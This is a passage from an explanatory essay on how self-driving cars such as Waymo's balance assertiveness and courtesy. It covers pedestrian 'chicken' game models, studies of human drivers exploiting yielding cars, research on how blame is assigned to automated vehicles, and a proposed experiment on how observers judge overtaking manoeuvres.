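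The study also concludes that human drivers "bullied" Lyft's cars more than Waymo's. Drivers who were on course to reach the meeting point after a Lyft car more often went first. But "bullied" seems too strong, since the Lyft cars had to brake only slightly harder than human drivers at the same junctions (0.65 against 0.61).

### From deferential to assertive

Waymo's cars in San Francisco were once so deferential that they always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time, according to NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Waymo then set out to make them "confidently assertive". In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic and that the company couldn't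 have expanded in such a busy city without the change.

A driver who followed two Waymos as they zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel compared them to an aggressive New York taxi. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Marc Schreiber was on a pedestrian crossing when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.

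NPR reports that Waymo didn't set out to make its cars bend rules, but Ludwick gives an example of a deliberate exception. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, because drivers also have a duty not to obstruct traffic. Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car did much the same when they softened its lane constraint.

The word "assertive" describes the car's driving in both the delivery truck and pedestrian crossing cases, but the two should be judged differently. Going around the truck helps everyone waiting behind and has no downside for anyone if the car can see far enough ahead. Accelerating the moment a pedestrian is clear saves the passenger perhaps a second and startles the pedestrian. That is anti-social on the definition used here, even if the software correctly calculated that the car could not hit him. A planner with a single setting for assertiveness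 would tend to produce both behaviours.

Observers also disagree with each other, and some have conflicting views of their own. Schreiber preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. Cossette Drossler, who rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe, doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when rolling through would be safe. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. A regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now takes them there, but said that some pass other cars alarmingly closely.

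Bindley's report relies on a handful of people and can't show how often the cars drove this way before or after the change. The crash figures also show no sign that the cars have become more dangerous. But assertive driving mainly benefits passengers and the drivers behind, and it can frighten pedestrians.

Self-driving cars can still be far too passive. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before she called the police. She asked whom she could yell at. With a human driver, she could have knocked on the window.

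### Playing chicken with a polite car

A car that always gives way encourages people to take advantage of it. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed this in *Pedestrians, autonomous vehicles, and cities* (2018) as a game of chicken at a pedestrian crossing. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian gives way to an ordinary car but walks out in front of a self-driving car and wins, knowing that it has no drunk or distracted driver and will obey the law.

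A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose that giving way costs a pedestrian one second, and that a clash would be as bad as losing C seconds. If the car presses on with probability p, then

expected cost of walking out = p × C

and the pedestrian does better by waiting only if p is greater than 1/C. If a clash is as bad as losing a million seconds, a one-in-a-million chance that the driver won't stop is enough to keep people on the kerb. If p is zero, walking out costs nothing, however terrible a collision would be.

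Pedestrians stay out of the road today partly because a driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, and nobody would want engineers to reproduce that risk. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined a 2050 in which dense city centres are gridlocked.

Roboticists call a milder version of this the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that yields to everybody makes little or no progress. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible solution on a real vehicle. Their software plays a repeated game of chicken in which the vehicle and the pedestrian each go slow or fast at every step. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer but is never certain to, so a pedestrian can't count on it.

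Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried an operator who could stop it instantly, while the pedestrians had to take small steps. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to clash, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when it treated a clash as being as bad for them as losing three seconds. That low value makes sense for such a slow vehicle, but it means the results can't be used to predict how people would behave in front of a car at 50 km/h. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, so they pushed harder because they knew that somebody would stop the vehicle.

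Soni and Fox suggest that a larger chance of coming uncomfortably close to people might be enough of a threat, without a collision. But a car that deliberately invades pedestrians' personal space frightens them to save its passenger time, which is anti-social driving by design. In an extension of the model to unequal players, the stronger player yields less and wins more often, so the heaviest vehicle would win most often.

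*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 493 people in Australia were more willing to cross the road in risky situations in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. They also thought it less risky. The survey may not show how much people actually exploit these cars, because people don't always do what they say they would in a questionnaire.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo with 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in front of another vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of other vehicles. The effect was small (d = −0.22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation), but it persisted when the researchers compared only traffic moving at similar speeds. The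 most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1%) than in front of other vehicles (14.4%).

The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting the Waymo, or may have learned that it brakes reliably and so feel safe with less room. They count the drivers' extra speed as support for exploitation, but this is unconvincing because a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away. At the median difference of 6.9 km/h, the gap grows by almost two metres every second. Overall, people seem to take somewhat more liberties with self-driving cars, but there is little evidence so far of the wholesale exploitation the game predicts.

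Engineers can make a car give way less readily without making it threatening if they treat avoiding collisions and giving way as separate rules. The car should always brake for anyone in its path, but it need not stop for someone on the kerb who has just waved it on, and it can take its turn promptly at a four-way stop. The courteous planners described earlier handle such cases by weighing the other person's interests instead of always giving way.

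Some pedestrians will still step out because they know the car will brake. This delays passengers, and the car's planning software can't discourage it without some kind of threat. Whether that is a problem depends on who ought to have priority on a city street. UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars may help cities shift towards neighbourhoods designed for people on foot.

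### Is a machine blamed more for the same act?

Researchers have studied blame for crashes more than ratings of everyday courtesy. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies of mistakes by self-driving cars and human drivers. People considered how difficult the situation was for both, but they blamed the self-driving car more, even in situations that could be harder for a machine.

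*Humans, machines, and double standards?* found a similar bias in accident dilemmas, where people generally judged a human driver's action more permissible than a self-driving car's. The paper suggests that people may dislike machines making life-and-death decisions at all. They may also find it easier to imagine themselves as the driver, choosing between two bad options in a fraction of a second.

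In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame for crashes with pedestrians among the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, they placed little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and government. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that people were also more likely to blame the automation and its maker than the human driver when the car was partly automated.

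In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found that people don't think the occupants of a driverless car control it, but still hold them responsible for harm because they expect occupants to foresee the consequences of using such a car.

Outside driving, people don't always judge machines more harshly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which people blamed a system less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. In one of its own experiments, with a story about hacking banks for money, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking, the human or the AI.

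The double standard on the road may therefore come less from machines' lack of feelings than from the time available to decide. It seems fair to expect more of a company that had years to choose its planner's rules than of a driver who had a second to swerve. Fleets also acquire reputations. When a Waymo tried to get past the rolling roadblock described earlier, Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, ended the headline with "Because Of Course It Did". The phrase treats the mistake as typical of Waymo, whereas a human driver who made it would have had no such reputation.

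### Harm, broken rules or nobody who cares

Observers might call a car's driving anti-social because it is dangerous, because it breaks a rule, or because they believe nobody in the car cares about them. The evidence that they respond mainly to harm is weak. Neither the car that stopped for the family nor the two that blocked a junction for 50 minutes hurt anyone. When the crash was more severe, the 396 participants blamed the government more, but how much they blamed each type of vehicle didn't change.

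Rule-breaking doesn't explain observers' judgements well either. People have complained about Waymos that made illegal U-turns and about Waymos that were too slow while obeying the law. In Cecchini and colleagues' study, ethicists gave weight to a driver's character. This gives some support to the idea that people look for signs of care, though the ethicists were judging only human drivers.

The street videos suggest that observers also react to movements they didn't expect. The family at the kerb would probably have been just as annoyed with a human driver. The passenger who shouted even offered the machine as an excuse, since a machine driving meant nobody had been rude on purpose.

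An experiment could separate these influences by showing people the same overtaking manoeuvre under different conditions. In each clip, filmed from the cyclist's position on a straight town road, a car passes a cyclist with a gap of 1.6 metres, which is legal in Germany. Researchers would vary two things on screen:

- The car passes at 20 or 50 km/h. Both speeds are legal, but the faster pass is more dangerous.
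- The centre line that the car crosses is dashed or solid. The car follows the same path, but crossing the solid line is illegal.

Each participant would watch all four combinations and rate how courteous, aggressive and frightening the driving was. Before watching, a quarter of the participants would read that the driver is a person who looks out for cyclists, and a quarter that the driver is a person who thinks cyclists don't belong on the road. Another quarter would read that the car is driven by software that gives extra weight to cyclists' safety, and the rest that it is driven by software that protects only its passengers. About 800 participants would be enough to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between human and machine drivers, or between considerate and indifferent ones.

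If observers judge mainly by harm, their ratings should depend most on speed. If they judge mainly by rules, the ratings should depend most on the line. If they judge mainly by whether the driver cares, the ratings should depend most on the descriptions, even though the car moves identically under each one.

If observers rated the considerate human above the considerate software for the same pass, the neuroscientists' argument would gain some support, but only as a claim about how people see machines. If they rated the two equally, they would seem to want a driver that gives their safety enough weight, whether or not it feels anything. Companies could then improve their cars' reputation by publishing those weights.
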